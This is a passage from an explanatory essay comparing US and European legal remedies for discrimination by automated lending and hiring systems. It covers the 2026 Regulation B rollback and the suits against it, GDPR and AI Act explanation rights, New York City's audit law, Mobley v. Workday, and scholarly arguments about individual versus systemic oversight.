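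Neither side has much evidence about the rule's effects. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the CFPB expects lenders' costs to fall but lacks the data to estimate by how much. The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers may face "reduced legal protections" or greater barriers to credit, while others may get lower prices or faster decisions.

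The new rule also leaves some uncertainty about statistics. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own results. The agency declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved. Another commenter asked it to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment. The CFPB left that question to the courts, so a large unexplained gap may still serve as evidence that a lender discriminated on purpose.

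### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued the CFPB in a federal court in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute and that the agency failed to analyse costs and benefits properly. It also objects to the comment period, which lasted 32 days and included a holiday, and claims that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. As NCLC notes, the plaintiff did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

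On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another suit, in Massachusetts. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as widening an ongoing legal battle. The plaintiffs want to restore the effects test and two other protections, including a broader ban on discouraging people from applying.

The National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs, sets out their case in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It points out that lenders still deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to White applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. Such figures support the claim that disparities persist, but they do not show whether Congress meant ECOA to cover them, which is the main legal question. As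 of early December 2026, neither court appears to have decided whether the rule is valid.

### Other American laws on lending outcomes

People can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, because the Supreme Court's decision on the Fair Housing Act still stands. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but an agency cannot overturn the Court's reading of the statute. Mortgage lenders must report data about their applications, including applicants' race, and the government publishes much of it. Researchers can therefore look for disparities at a mortgage lender without its permission, but there is no comparable public source for credit cards.

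Disparate-impact rules for credit cards, car loans and personal loans now depend largely on the states. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders by letter that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026. Massachusetts used its own powers against the student lender Earnest in 2025.

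Lenders have begun to challenge the state rules as well. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the courts accept this argument, it could threaten similar laws in other states. If they reject it, a national lender will still have to test its outcomes to comply with state law. One commenter on the CFPB's proposal expected banks' compliance programmes to change little for this reason.

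Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many new cases of this kind. An executive order of April 2025 made it government policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order also required the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, to review its pending cases that relied on the theory. Private plaintiffs and state officials can still sue. State regulators, unlike private plaintiffs, can also examine the lenders they supervise without waiting for a complaint.

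### What European law lets people ask

The GDPR gives people some protection against decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. People can contest such a decision and ask for a human to review it, and they have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

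In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a customer was entitled to an explanation of her automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because the assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula was not enough, because the explanation had to be concise and intelligible.

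The Court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have altered the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

A lender in town 1 could comply fully by telling each refused applicant that two more years of credit history would have led to approval. Applicants in town 2 would receive the same counterfactual. The ruling greatly strengthened people's right to understand their own cases, but it did not give them a right to data about other applicants.

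European discrimination law covers group outcomes, and claimants may use statistics to prove indirect discrimination. But as the DUO case showed, those statistics are hard to get because the GDPR restricts the collection of sensitive data such as ethnicity.

### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The AI Act contains a right to explanation and a separate set of duties for developers. When an organisation uses a high-risk system to help make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions in which a human official relied on an AI system's output, unlike the GDPR's protections, which cover wholly automated decisions.

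The duties on developers concern the system as a whole. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for possible biases and take steps to prevent them. They must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts in their technical documentation. After a system goes on sale, they must keep collecting and analysing performance data, which could reveal drift. The Act also lets developers use sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This partly removes the obstacle investigators met in the DUO case.

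These duties require developers to look for problems across many decisions, but they do not prescribe a measure such as the adverse impact ratio or set a maximum gap between groups. Developers also do not have to publish approval rates by group. National authorities can demand the documentation, but a refused applicant normally cannot, so she would have to complain to an authority about a suspected pattern without having seen the data.

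Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The right to explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until these duties apply.

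### A hiring audit that few employers published

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to publish statistics about it, but not to explain why it rejected anyone. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The employer must also tell candidates in advance that it uses such a tool. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 complies as long as it publishes the figure, although rejected candidates could use the figure to help them sue under other laws.

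Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

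The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one not complying, but the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Complaints are a poor way to enforce a law about group statistics, because a rejected candidate has little reason to suspect that an audit is missing.

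### One applicant and a billion rejections

*Mobley v. Workday* shows that a rejected candidate can sue without an explanation or an audit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. Every company turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

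In July 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though it was not hiring anyone itself. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to continue on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday objected that these people had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. The judge gave more weight to the question they shared, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older applicants.

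Neither ruling decided whether the software was biased. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period, so comparing outcomes could be very informative. Litigation may give Mobley's lawyers data he could not have obtained as a job applicant. Because many employers used the same vendor, the case could also reveal whether they were all rejecting the same people.

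Under a law like the new Regulation B, the case would probably have ended in 2024, because the judge had already dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley also had unusually suggestive facts to start with. Someone who had applied for three jobs and been rejected at midday would have had much less to put in a complaint.

### Is an individual right the wrong remedy?

Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to an explanation is probably not the best remedy for harmful algorithms. Part of their argument was that the GDPR's text left it unclear whether such a right existed. The Court of Justice has since removed much of that uncertainty, but the rest of their argument does not depend on how lawyers read the text.

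Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", the assumption that people can protect themselves once the law gives them information. Few people have the time, money and expertise to question an automated decision, just as few read privacy policies before agreeing to them. Even someone who does investigate sees only her own case, while the harm may fall on a group. Edwards and Veale still thought that explanations centred on one person's case could help users explore how a system behaves. But they put more hope in duties that apply before anyone is harmed, such as assessing a system's likely impact, designing it with safeguards, and having outside experts certify it.

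Later evidence supports much of this. In the FCA's experiment, fuller explanations made people less likely to object to flawed logic, and the disparity in DUO's checks lasted more than ten years even though the formula was simple enough for anyone to understand. The 2026 change to Regulation B also illustrates a political risk, which is that a government can keep a visible individual right while removing the oversight that would find a pattern. For credit cards and personal loans, the federal rules now guarantee reasons for a refusal but do not address unintended group disparities.

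Kaminski (2019) argues in *Binary Governance* that lawmakers should not treat individual rights as the weaker alternative to systemic oversight. She distinguishes three reasons for regulating algorithms. The first is to prevent bias and errors, and she agrees that systemic oversight does this better. The second is to respect people's dignity, which suffers when a machine judges them and nobody will tell them why. The third is to make decision-makers show that their reasons are legitimate. An unbiased system could still fail on dignity or legitimacy, and an audit would not fix that.

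Kaminski also argues that each approach makes the other work better. Regulators who oversee firms mostly through private cooperation can grow too close to them, and people who demand explanations and contest decisions provide an outside check. Individuals also need someone with the power to investigate what they cannot see. For example, in the Apple Card case, customers' complaints prompted an analysis that no customer could have carried out.

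In that example, the complaints had this effect only because a regulator had the authority to demand the data and was willing to use it. Kaminski's main criticism of the European system is that too little of the oversight is public. The GDPR requires firms to assess the impact of risky data processing but not to publish the assessments, so the people affected cannot use them to decide whether to complain. Local Law 144 does require publication, but the city has done little to enforce it.
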